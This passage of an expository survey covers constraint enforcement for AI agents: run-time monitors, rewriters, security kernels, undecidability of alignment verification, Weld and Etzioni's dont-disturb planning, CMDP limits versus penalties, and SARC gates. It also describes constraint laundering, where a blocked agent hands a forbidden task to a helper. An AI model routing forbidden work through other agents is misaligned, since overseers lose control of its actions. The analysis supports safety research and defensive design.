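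Static analysis, however, does not slow the program down, and it finds problems before there is any half-finished work to undo. Where it cannot decide a property exactly, it can enforce a stricter one. For example, an analysis can guarantee that programs stop by accepting only those that stop within 100 steps, but it then also rejects every program that would stop later.

A rewriter must produce a program that satisfies the security policy and, if the original already satisfied it, is equivalent to the original. This allows a rewriter to enforce some information-flow requirements that no monitor can. In one example, a directory contains a secret file, and a program must behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. A monitor could run a second copy of the program without the file and compare the two, but equivalent runs need not match step by step, so the monitor might have to wait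 forever before allowing the next step. A rewriter can change the program so that every directory listing omits the file. A program that would have ignored the file then behaves as before, and any other program can no longer react to it, so the rewriter doesn't need to determine which kind it was given.

Hamlen and colleagues also corrected Schneider's account of monitors. In their counterexample, a program signals that it has finished with a resource, and a service then gives the resource to another program. The rule forbids a program from using the resource after sending the signal. This rule meets Schneider's conditions because a monitor can recognise the forbidden use when the program attempts it. By then, though, two programs hold the resource, and neither the service nor the monitor can revoke their access. To prevent this, the monitor would have to block the false signal, which requires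 predicting whether the program will use the resource again. Hamlen and colleagues therefore counted a property as enforceable by a monitor only if a rewriter could also enforce it, because a rewriter's output must satisfy the property in full.

### Kernels and faults of omission

Many secure systems rely on a security kernel, a small component that guarantees the security of the whole. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether a kernel could guarantee safety in the engineering sense too. He concluded that it can rigorously guarantee that "certain faults of commission will not occur". A fault of commission is doing something harmful, as opposed to failing to do something necessary, which is a fault of omission. The approach is attractive for agents based on language models because engineers would only have to verify the small kernel, not the very large model.

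A kernel cannot detect a fault that does not involve it. Schneider notes that Rushby's result covers only sequences of functions the kernel provides. It does not cover omissions either. The security analyst agent in *CaMeLoT* that never disconnects the compromised computer makes no forbidden call, so a kernel has nothing to block.

Stopping a program can itself be a fault, as when the program is keeping an aircraft level in flight. Hamlen and colleagues show formally that a monitor whose only response is to stop the program cannot enforce a rule that the program must never stop. Schneider saw no obstacle to using security automata in safety-critical systems, because most of the requirements there are safety properties. That is reasonable for a disk agent, which does no damage when it halts, but a system that must keep running needs another response, such as switching to a simpler controller,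 and somebody has to show that this response is safe.

### Rice's theorem and the case for architecture

The argument about the boot sector applies far more widely. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless every program's function has it or none does.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI models. They assume there is already a judge, a program J(i, o) that returns true if output o is acceptable for input i, and ask whether a verifier could decide, for any model, whether all its outputs would satisfy the judge. They argue informally that no verifier could. If one existed, it would be possible to build a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. The model would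 produce an unacceptable output if the verifier approved it and only acceptable outputs otherwise, so the verifier would be wrong in both cases.

Melo and colleagues conclude that alignment should be "a guaranteed property from the AI architecture" rather than something developers impose afterwards on an arbitrary model. They propose starting with a finite set of components and operations that provably have the desired property, and building systems only from these. They also want every system to be guaranteed to halt.

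The theorem alone gives no reason to prefer architecture over added checks, because it applies wherever the constraint is. It rules out a single test that works for all programs, but not a proof about one particular program. Proof-carrying code uses such proofs. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that it is safe, and the user's computer checks the proof before running the program. Hamlen and colleagues note that some properties are undecidable for programs alone but decidable for programs paired with proofs.

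The practical design that Melo and colleagues propose is a run-time check. A network with L-bit inputs has 2ᴸ possible inputs, so testing them all is possible in principle but infeasible in practice. They suggest instead running the judge on each output and replacing any output it rejects with one it accepts. The guarantee comes from the judge, so the model inside can be any model that halts. They call the combination an architecture, but it could equally be described as an arbitrary model with a check added afterwards.

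The model is required to halt because the judge cannot evaluate an output that never arrives. This requirement is unnecessary for a safety property, because a model that computes forever without acting breaks no rule, although it also completes no task. The judge does have to halt, since otherwise the monitor could not decide whether to allow the next step.

Melo and colleagues also observe that the guarantee can disappear when a model runs in a loop as an agent, because their judge evaluates single outputs. Reading a file and then sending a message may be unacceptable even if each action is acceptable on its own. They limit the number of steps, which guarantees that the agent halts. Schneider's two-state automaton addresses the problem of unacceptable sequences, because it retains information about earlier steps.

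*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no general method can decide whether an AI system capable of any computation is aligned. It also notes that the theorem applies to what a program computes, not to features of its description, such as having at most 100 states. But a feature of the description can guarantee something about behaviour. For example, if a program is written so that it can change files only through a tool that first checks the backup log, and the tool works, the program will never delete an unprotected file. Type checkers rely on the same principle. They reject some safe programs so that they can always give an answer.

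The same work points out that Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies to any logical framework rich enough to describe such a system, so some true statements cannot be proved within the framework. The theorem does not imply that the safety of any particular system is one of them.

### The safety question for access rights

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied a similar problem in computer security. *Protection in Operating Systems* models a system's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". Commands check that certain rights are present and then change the table. For example, the owner of a file can give somebody else the right to read it. The paper uses "safety" in a third sense, in which a system is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that did not have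 it before. In a system of several agents, the question might be whether the disk agent could ever obtain the right to delete B, perhaps through a helper agent that it creates.

They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each program in the table represents one cell of the tape, and ownership links it to the next. A program's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, for one program at a time, the machine's current state. Commands reproduce the machine's rules. One particular right appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether that will happen.

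An algorithm can answer the question under some restrictions, such as allowing each command to make only one change to the table. Commands can test whether a right is present but not whether it is absent, so removing rights never helps anybody to obtain one. The shortest route to a leak therefore consists of grants, with at most one creation at the start. For g kinds of right, S programs and O objects (programs count as objects too), this route has at most g(S + 1)(O + 1) + 1 commands before the leak, so an algorithm can try every possibility. With four kinds of right, two programs and no other objects, the limit is 37 commands. But Harrison and colleagues considered this class of systems unrealistic. In their model of Unix, even creating a file takes two changes, one to add the file and one to record its owner.

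If commands can make several changes but cannot create programs or objects, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete. In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a different system in which the question can be decided in time proportional to the system's size, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*. Minsky and Sandhu later studied what separates decidable systems from undecidable ones.

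Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people verifying operating systems, who would just have to work on restricted or individual cases. They compared it with ambiguity in grammars. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but somebody can write a grammar for the programming language Algol and prove it unambiguous.

This supports part of what Melo and colleagues recommend. A designer who wants proofs should choose a design in which the relevant questions are decidable. Forbidding agents to create other agents or new objects, for instance, makes the question about access rights decidable. But the restriction can apply to the permission system around the agent without affecting how the agent makes decisions.

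### Whether alignment is solvable

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Großmann argues more broadly that alignment is not solvable, based partly on undecidability and partly on the computation that decidable problems require. Checking a system against a formula in linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete, and verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. Both results suggest exponential time in the worst case. Großmann also cites a 2021 proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no monitor can decide in general whether an action will cause harm.

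Großmann acknowledges that the verification results describe worst cases and that people can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions, but claims that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions. Worst-case results matter for a general guarantee, but they are a poor guide to how hard a particular system is to verify. Model checkers handle many problems that are PSPACE-complete in general, and Fernandes and colleagues used one to verify their simulated taxi.

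A monitor cannot enforce "cause no harm", because whether an action causes harm depends on everything that happens afterwards. But it can check whether a file has an entry in the backup log before allowing the deletion, so it can enforce the backup rule. Großmann's case is stronger where nobody knows how to replace "cause no harm" with rules of this kind, as with an agent that gives advice to millions of people.

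Großmann considers two replies. One is Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that provides quantitative guarantees. Großmann answers that the guarantees hold only if the specification and the world model are right, and that an accurate world model is a strong assumption in an open environment. The objection also applies to simple monitors, since a check on deletions is only as reliable as the backup log. But a log is much easier to keep accurate than a world model.

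The other reply is that approximate alignment may be good enough. Großmann answers that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times. This is a serious objection to safeguards that work most of the time, such as training a model to behave well, but a weaker one to a check that blocks the deletion of any file that has no log entry, however often the agent tries. That check fails when the log is wrong or when another command can destroy the file, and a single gap can affect every copy of the agent.

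## Constraints inside a planner

A run-time check acts only when the agent attempts an action, after it has settled on a plan. A planner can apply the same rule earlier, while it is still choosing actions, and look for another way to do the task. Weld and Etzioni worked out how to do this for softbots (software robots), programs that carry out a user's requests by issuing commands to a computer. They added two primitive constraints, dont-disturb and restore, to a classical planner, which has a complete description of the initial state and of what every action does.

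### Dont-disturb and restore

The constraint dont-disturb(C) forbids the agent to make the condition C false. Weld and Etzioni write the backup rule as

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

which means that anything on the disk must either be on tape or still exist as a file. The variable f can stand for any file, so the rule protects each one separately.

Let W₀ describe the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the plan's jth action, and let Cθ be the condition C with particular objects in place of its variables. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ,

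if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

where W ⊨ Cθ means that Cθ follows from the description W. If B is a file at the start, then after every action B must be on tape or still be a file.

The weaker constraint restore(C) applies only to the final state. For example, restore(compressed(f)) lets the agent uncompress old mail files to search them, as long as it compresses them again afterwards. If G is the goal, the plan satisfies restore(C) when, for every θ,

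if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then either Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Dont-disturb takes priority over the user's goal, which takes priority over restore. So the agent refuses to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting valuable files, but it carries out a command even if it must leave a file uncompressed to do so. The formula for restore only partly captures this priority, because it makes an exception when the goal itself requires an uncompressed file but not when every available plan leaves one. The planning method is more lenient, because it drops any clean-up task it cannot complete.

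### Testing each action

The planner works backwards from the goal. It picks something that has to become true and considers adding an action that would make it true. Before adding the action, it compares each of the action's effects E with each constraint C and computes violation(E, C), the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. For example, if C is P ∨ Q and the effect makes P false, the result is ¬Q. If the result is "false", there is no conflict. Otherwise, the planner chooses one of four responses.

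| Response | When it is available | Example on the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true in the initial state | The agent deletes a temporary file that it created itself |
| Confront | The effect happens only under some condition | Emptying the trash deletes B only if B is in it, so the planner first moves B out |
| Evade | The constraint permits the effect if something else is true | The planner copies B to tape before deleting it |
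| Refuse | Always | The planner leaves the action out and looks for another |

Suppose the planner considers deleting B. The test returns ¬written.to.tape(B), so the deletion breaks the rule unless B is on tape. The planner cannot disavow the effect, because B was a file at the start. Nor can it confront the effect, because the delete command removes a file unconditionally. It must write B to tape first or leave out the deletion.

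If the computer has no tape drive, no action can put B on tape, so the planner has to reject B and try A and C instead. The test returns a condition for these files too, but both already have backups, so the planner needs no extra step. If A is also locked, there is no safe plan, so the agent should turn down the request.

The test covers every action whose description includes the forbidden effect, so the designer doesn't have to write a separate check for each command. But the rule as written allows overwriting B with an empty file, because B is still a file afterward. A condition on the file's contents would prevent this, provided that the description of every command that can change a file lists that change. Weld and Etzioni require action descriptions to list all effects explicitly, and the guarantee holds only if those lists are complete and correct.

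To handle a restore constraint, the planner first finds a safe plan without considering tidiness, then adds goals to clean up whatever the plan disturbed. It also checks the clean-up actions, since wiping a counter can drop crumbs on a clean floor. This method can miss a tidy plan, because if the planner picks an action that makes a permanent mess, it does not go back and try another that would achieve the same goal. Weld and Etzioni found no such failures in the cases they investigated, and suggest this is because most actions in software and kitchens are easy to reverse.

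### The cost of the test

Each call to the violation test takes time O(ec), where e is the number of facts the action can change and c is the number of basic conditions in the constraints when written in a standard logical form. If an action can change five facts and the constraints contain 20 conditions, the test makes on the order of 100 comparisons. The responses are also fast. For instance, refusing takes constant time, and disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state.

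The effect on the whole search is much harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves the planner with fewer options, which can speed it up. But confronting and evading add new goals, and the remaining safe plans may be much longer than the unsafe ones, so the planner may search far deeper or never stop. The test can also be too strict when the planner has not yet chosen which file an action will affect. The resulting plans are still safe, but the planner may miss others that are also safe. Weld and Etzioni believed that fixing this would take exponential time in the worst case.

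These results are theoretical. Etzioni and Weld's article about the softbot they had built, *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (1994), described the safety ideas as "preliminary and as yet unimplemented".

### Why only new violations count

Suppose a user wants nobody else to be able to read his files, but others can already read one of them. A constraint requiring every file to be private throughout the run would rule out every plan, because the initial state breaks it. Dont-disturb only forbids the agent from making more files readable.

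This also means that dont-disturb constraints can never contradict each other. As long as nothing else changes the world, an agent that does nothing leaves every condition as it was, so it satisfies any set of them. Several people can therefore each give a softbot their own dont-disturb constraints without anyone checking that they are compatible, although the agent may then be unable to do anything useful. For ordinary constraints on behaviour, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a set is consistent.

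Under Weld and Etzioni's definition, dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) forbids nothing, because a contradiction is never true in the initial state. They claim that the constraint is legal and tells the agent never to change whether P is true of anything. That instruction needs two constraints, dont-disturb(P(x)) and dont-disturb(¬P(x)), and the agent can satisfy both by leaving P unchanged.

*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) takes the stricter approach of requiring a given condition to be false throughout the plan, so a task that starts with the condition true has no solution. Its planner learns during the search which states lead inevitably to the condition, and can abandon those states early. In a large experiment, this often worked better than discarding only states in which the condition already held. Weld and Etzioni's test examines one action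 at a time, so it cannot detect that a state will inevitably lead to a violation later.

Because only new violations count, the agent has no duty to repair or prevent harm that it did not cause. It can leave the readable file readable, and it need not intervene if a second program is about to erase B. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which gave Weld and Etzioni their title, also forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction. They considered covering such harm by adding an argument specifying whose actions a constraint applies to, such as "self", "Sam" or "everyone". But the agent does not know what other people are trying to do, so it might tidy up while they are still working. It might also spend all its time looking for dangers instead of doing its job. The extension would also lose the guarantee of consistency, because doing nothing would no longer satisfy a constraint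 on everyone once somebody else started deleting files.

### Why not a utility function or a proof

Weld and Etzioni decided against giving the agent a utility function, which ranks states of the world by how good they are, because they thought it would turn planning into optimisation. An agent with constraints can stop at the first plan that achieves its goal and obeys them, whereas an agent looking for the best plan may have to examine every plan.

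They accepted that constraints are less expressive. A dont-disturb constraint cannot express that a large benefit elsewhere is worth a small risk to one file, and they left open whether a planner could handle such trade-offs without computationally demanding decision theory. They also wanted agents to be thrifty, using as little of a valuable resource as possible, but finding the thriftiest plan may raise the same problem of having to examine every plan.

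The other alternative was to describe harm in a general temporal logic and have the agent prove each action harmless before taking it. Weld and Etzioni called this elegant but computationally intractable. Their violation test is in effect a very limited proof of the same kind. It is fast because they restricted what a constraint can express and required every action description to list the action's effects, so the planner never has to work out indirect consequences.

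They also rejected building safety into simple reactive agents, which respond to situations without planning. Designers would have to engineer the agent's behaviour separately for each goal, and again for each user with a different idea of harm. With dont-disturb, a user can change the constraint without changing the planner.

### When the model is wrong

Dont-disturb protects B in the real world only if the planner's model is accurate. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state, that every action has a single predictable result, and that nothing else changes the world. They said the most important open problem was weakening the assumptions of complete information and a static world.

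A classical planner treats any fact missing from its description as false, so if its description of the disk omits a file D, then D does not exist in the model. If the agent deletes the folder containing D, the test does not count the loss of D as a violation. Allowing the planner to treat facts as unknown does not solve this, because dont-disturb protects only conditions that follow from the initial description. The agent would also have to find out what is in the folder before deleting it.

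The same researchers were already working on planners that gather information. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) treats a fact missing from the model as unknown, so the planner has to use sensors to find out whether it is true. *The XII Planner* (Weld, Golden and Etzioni) describes a working planner that accepts incomplete information but still treats the information it has as correct. *Leap Before You Look* describes PUCCINI, a planner that combines incomplete information with a "hands-off" label, which forbids the agent to change a particular fact. Without such a label, a planner could satisfy a request to find a file named paper.tex by renaming another file. None of this protects B if the planner's model wrongly records that B has a backup. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022)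 treats incomplete models as inevitable in practice.

Unpredictable results cause a different failure. The plan "archive B, then delete B" is safe in a model where archiving always works, but it loses the data if the tape jams and the agent deletes B anyway. *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (2023) addresses this by applying safety rules to every state that an action might lead to. Under such a rule, the agent may try to archive B, since B survives even if the attempt fails, but may delete B only in states where the backup exists. These rules can also force the agent to act when safety depends on it. This goes beyond dont-disturb, but doing nothing may then be unsafe, so the rules can conflict. Like a cost limit of exactly zero, a rule that covers every outcome also forbids all deletions if any of them might remove the wrong file.

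The assumption that nothing else changes the world fails if another program can write to the tape. If that program overwrites the tape after the agent has archived B, the plan's next step deletes the only remaining copy, even though the plan satisfied the constraint when the planner made it. A run-time check for the backup immediately before the deletion would catch this, so an agent may need such a check even if its planner includes the constraint.

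### Minimising side effects

A dont-disturb constraint also requires someone to list what to protect. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) argues that constraints work well when designers know exactly what an agent must avoid, but are too inflexible as a general way to prevent side effects. A cooking agent should break eggs but not a vase, for example, and nobody can list in advance everything it should leave intact. The paper instead proposes reducing the agent's reward by a penalty for its impact on the environment.

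In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues brought this idea to classical planning. Their simplest measure counts the facts that differ between the initial and final states, leaving out changes that the goal asks for. A plan with a count of zero satisfies a restore constraint for every fact in the model. Such a plan often doesn't exist, so they look for the plan with the lowest count. They add a final stage to the planning problem in which the planner must account for each fact, at a cost of 0 if it is unchanged and 1 if it has changed. An ordinary planner that minimises cost then finds the plan with the fewest side effects.

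In the disk example, counting changed facts gives the wrong answer. Deleting B changes one fact, while deleting A and C changes two, so the planner deletes B. Klassen and colleagues' other measures do better because they consider what other people or machines can still do after the plan. One of them counts the goals that somebody could achieve before the plan but not after it. The owner could recover A and C from tape if they were deleted, but could never read B again if it were, so a planner that minimises the number of lost goals deletes A and C.

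The experiments show the same difference. In one problem, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, which blocks a beaver and a raccoon. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts and blocked all three of the animals' goals. A plan that minimised changed facts changed 13 but still blocked all three goals. Minimising blocked goals left only one blocked, though planning took 38 seconds instead of half a second. The method assumes that the other agents wait until the truck has finished, and it can protect only things that the model represents.

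Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, weigh the number of changed facts against the cost of the plan. They tested an exact count and an approximation that needs less computation but can count the same fact more than once if several actions change it. Within 30 minutes per problem, a standard planner found optimal plans for 948 of 1,847 benchmark problems. With the approximation, it solved 893 when each changed fact counted the same as one unit of action cost, but with the exact count it never solved more than 138. This supports Weld and Etzioni's worry about optimisation, although much of the difficulty comes from how the exact method rewrites the problem. Both methods treat all facts as equally important, so they too would delete B. Pozanco and colleagues leave user-defined weights for facts to future work.

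These methods rank side effects below the goal, as restore does. If A is locked and the agent cannot make new backups, a planner that minimises side effects deletes B, because no other plan achieves the goal. Pozanco and colleagues see this as an advantage, because nobody can tell in advance which facts a planner can preserve without making the task impossible, and minimising changes never rules out a solution. But Weld and Etzioni thought that when the harm is serious, it is sometimes better to refuse an order. Their view is easier to defend for a planner with a fixed list of irreplaceable files, because a refusal usually does little harm and the user can override it.

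A related approach in reinforcement learning also deals with changes that the agent did not cause. An agent that tries to keep the world as it was may stop people from changing it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead proposes rewarding the agent for preserving its ability to do future tasks, without giving it a reason to interfere with other causes of change. The method does not yet extend to environments where chance affects what happens.

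### Language models as planners

Many robots now get their plans from a language model instead of a search algorithm. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested planners that have to infer the safety constraints themselves. They built 12,279 tasks in which certain actions are dangerous under certain conditions, such as putting a knife on a table when a child is near it. Each task has a counter d that starts at zero and increases whenever an action triggers a danger. A plan is safe if it achieves the goal with d at zero. The format can also include actions that lower d, such as cleaning up a spill. This would let a plan cause a danger and then cancel it out, which makes the constraint closer to restore than to dont-disturb.

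The researchers kept only tasks for which conventional planning programs, given the full model, could find a safe plan. The language models received the same actions, goal and facts, including that a child was near the table, but not the danger conditions. Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models from 2025 or earlier on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of them, but more than 28% of its plans were dangerous. The safest model, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, still triggered a danger in nearly one in five of its workable plans.

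Among 18 open-source models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in the share of plans that worked, but only 4.5 points in how often the models avoided danger. Adding irrelevant actions to the task description made the models less safe. GPT-5-mini still produced workable plans almost every time, but the share of tasks it completed safely fell by 22.9 points. Extra actions can slow down a planner that uses Weld and Etzioni's test, but they do not change which effects the test rejects.

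The experiment shows the risk of leaving out danger conditions and relying on the planner to infer what counts as harm. It does not measure how well language models obey danger conditions they are given.

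## Constraints kept separate from the reward

Weld and Etzioni kept their planner's constraints separate from its goal. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) similarly keeps an agent's constraints separate from the reward it maximises, by limiting costs instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward.

### Limits and penalties

The standard reference on CMDPs is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. In a CMDP, the agent solves the problem

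maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(Sₜ, Aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(Sₜ, Aₜ)] ≤ d

where r is the reward, c is the cost, d is the limit, and E is the average over all the runs that the policy could produce. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. A model can have several costs, each with its own limit. With a penalty M, the agent instead solves an ordinary Markov decision process:

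maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(Sₜ, Aₜ) − M c(Sₜ, Aₜ))]

The limit d caps the cost a policy may incur, whatever the reward. With a penalty M, the cost incurred depends on the reward available, because M sets only how much reward is needed to offset each unit of cost.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) and the course notes *Linear programming formulation* show how to solve a CMDP. Let x(s, a) be how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward and the expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the problem is a linear program, and each limit adds one inequality. The solution also gives the policy, in which the agent chooses a in s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, a') over all actions a'.

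In a CMDP, the best policy can depend on where the agent starts, and the agent may have to choose actions at random. With n limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that never randomises and is best from every starting point.

### How SARC declares constraints

A CMDP takes its costs and limits as given. Besanson deals with the earlier step of turning a law, contract or company rule into something that a language-model agent cannot ignore. SARC (state, action space, reward and constraints) has three classes of constraint: hard constraints, which forbid violations under any policy; soft constraints, which allow violations at a declared cost; and escalation constraints, which describe when a human must take over.

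Each constraint has five fields: its source, its class, the condition that triggers it, how the system verifies that condition, and how the system responds. For the disk agent, three constraints might look like this:

| Field | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Company rule on data loss | Operations team | File owner |
| Class | Hard | Soft | Escalation |
| Condition | The agent tries to delete a file that has no backup | The agent has deleted over 20 GB in an hour | The agent tries to delete a file over 10 GB |
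| Verification | Before the action | After the action | Before the action |
| Response | Block the deletion | Log it and slow down later deletions | Suspend the deletion and ask the owner |

Besanson also requires an operating point for each constraint, a setting that balances missed violations against false alarms and staff time. An escalation constraint needs a time limit too, based on how long people can still reverse the action. If nobody answers in time, the system refuses.

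SARC enforces the constraints at four points. A pre-action gate checks an action before the system carries it out. An action-time monitor watches the tool while it runs and can interrupt it. A post-action auditor compares the state before and after the action. An escalation router passes cases to a human and returns the human's decision. Hard constraints belong at the gate, or at the monitor if the action produces its effects gradually. The auditor acts too late to enforce them, because it can prevent only the next action.

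A constraint on one agent doesn't prevent a forbidden task if that agent can hand the task to another. Besanson calls this constraint laundering. If the disk agent asks a helper agent to delete B, the backup rule has to apply to the helper too. If the helper cannot read the backup log, the system has to check the log before it passes on the task.

Soft constraints are less separate from the reward, since a declared cost per violation works much like a penalty. SARC also leaves out the transition probabilities that an agent needs to calculate an optimal policy. Besanson sees a SARC specification as the input to a CMDP where the problem allows it, but leaves the formal translation to future work.

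### When a finite penalty is enough

Besanson supports keeping hard constraints out of the reward with a small counterexample. An agent can choose a safe act, which earns nothing, or a risky act, which earns G with probability 1 − ε and violates a hard constraint with probability ε. A violation carries a penalty of M. The risky act is therefore worth (1 − ε)G − εM, and the agent prefers it whenever

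ε < G/(G + M)

With G = 1 and M = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.001. If the chance of a violation is 0.0005, the risky act is worth about 0.5 and the agent takes it. A CMDP with a limit of zero forbids the risky act however large G is.

The example proves that for every M there is an ε small enough that the agent still chooses the unsafe act, but not that a single ε has this effect for every M. If ε is 0.0005, any M above 1,999 makes the agent choose the safe act. Besanson claims more broadly that in some settings no finite penalty is large enough, but the example is not such a setting once ε is fixed.

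A finite penalty is enough for any known problem with finitely many states and actions, as long as some policy never violates the constraint. Let V be the highest expected reward of any policy, W the highest expected reward of a policy that never violates the constraint, and δ the smallest expected cost among the non-random policies that sometimes do. If the penalty M is greater than (V − W)/δ, every non-random policy that risks a violation is worth at most V − Mδ, which is less than W. Randomising cannot make an unsafe policy optimal either, because an optimal policy for a single reward can randomise only between equally good actions. For the disk agent with file A locked, V is 9, W is 0 and δ is 1, so any penalty above 9 protects B.

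Massiani, Heim and colleagues proved a similar result in *Safe Value Functions* (2021) for systems without randomness, including some that move continuously. In some states, the agent can still avoid failure for ever. In all others, failure is certain but may take a while, as when a robot has driven off a shelf but not yet hit the floor. If this delay has an upper bound, then whenever the penalty for failure exceeds some finite size, every optimal policy avoids failure where it can and earns as much as the best safe policy.

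The necessary penalty can be very large. If a failure comes T steps after the mistake that caused it, the agent counts only γᵀ of the penalty when it makes the mistake. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a delay of 44 steps, that is about 1%. The penalty also depends on the details of the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. Any penalty above zero was enough when they rewarded the satellite only for settling at the target distance, but they needed a penalty of 111 when they gave it a reward of 1 per step for being close to that distance at any speed.

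So the counterexample is more convincing as an argument about what designers know. A designer who does not know ε, or who expects the task reward to change, cannot be confident that M is large enough. Besanson adds that a very large M makes the reward signal numerically hard to learn from. However, Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated robot tasks in which plain penalties outperformed algorithms designed for constraints.

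With a limit of zero, the designer needs to know only whether ε is above zero, not how large it is. But even this can be hard to learn from experience. If ε is 0.001 and the agent tries the risky act 100 times, there is a 90% chance that it sees no violation. It may then estimate ε as zero and take the risky act under either method.

### Limits above zero

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the designer accepts a 1% chance of a violation. If the agent takes the risky act with probability θ, the chance of a violation is 0.05θ, so θ can be at most 0.2. The best policy in the CMDP takes the risky act one time in five and earns 0.19G on average.

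No penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. The risky act is worth 0.95G − 0.05M, so the agent always takes it if M is below 19G and never takes it if M is above 19G. At exactly 19G, both acts are worth zero, so every mixture of them is equally good. The policy the designer wants is then optimal, but so is taking the risk every time, which carries five times the permitted chance of a violation. Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to argue that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

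Szepesvári calls the belief that the right penalty turns a constrained Markov decision process into an ordinary one the "scalarization fallacy". He compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses at random, every strategy gives Alice the same expected result, but Bob can exploit any strategy of hers except choosing at random.

Penalties can still help to solve a CMDP if the learning algorithm keeps adjusting M, raising it while the current policy is over the limit and lowering it while the policy is under. Szepesvári argues that M has to change faster than the policy. In his simulation of a choice between two actions, the policy settled at the limit when M changed faster, but swung between the two extremes when the policy changed faster. He concludes that the reward hypothesis is too narrow for problems with limits, but that methods developed for a single reward remain useful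 for solving them.

Under a randomised policy, a run in which the agent takes the risky act still has a 5% chance of a violation, because the 1% limit applies only to the average across runs. Szepesvári also notes that a decision that depends on chance is hard to explain or take responsibility for. If the designer rules out randomising, the agent in this example has to choose the safe act and earn nothing. In larger problems, deciding whether a policy that never randomises can meet the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

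### What a reward can express

These results bear on the reward hypothesis, the claim that a single reward can capture any goal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested a version of this claim in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of traces of a fixed length. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

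One of their examples can be restated in terms of backups. Suppose an agent decides in the morning whether to delete the copy of a file on disk, and in the evening whether to delete the copy on tape. The state records only the time of day. The agent may delete at most one copy, so three policies are acceptable: keep both copies, delete only the disk copy, or delete only the tape copy. If a reward makes all three equally good, then deleting must be as good as keeping at both times. Deleting both copies is then just as good, so no Markov reward makes exactly the three acceptable policies optimal.

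If the acceptable policies don't have to be equally good, the designer can get around this by putting a small penalty on each deletion, which ranks deleting both copies last. The designer can also add the morning's decision to the state, so that the reward can penalise deleting the last copy.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* to find the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They point out that the results of Abel and colleagues apply to rewards that are Markov in the same states as the environment. They also discuss a counterexample in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. Neither a reward nor a constraint on traces can distinguish these policies.

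The conditions Bowling and colleagues identify build on the axioms of expected utility theory, which do not allow an agent to prefer a mixture of two options to each of the two options alone. A CMDP with a limit above zero requires such a preference. In the example with a 1% limit, taking the risky act one time in five is better than always or never taking it. A defender of the reward hypothesis can therefore reply that the limit is not a coherent goal, and that the designer should decide how bad a violation is and let the agent weigh it. This reply is reasonable if the designer chose the limit as a rough guide, but less helpful if a regulator set it, because the designer then cannot decide how to trade violations against reward.

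Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a more general result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If a designer uses some rule to rank policies by several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the ranking comes from a fixed weighted sum of those rewards. Maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold does not meet this condition, except in special cases such as when every policy is above the threshold.

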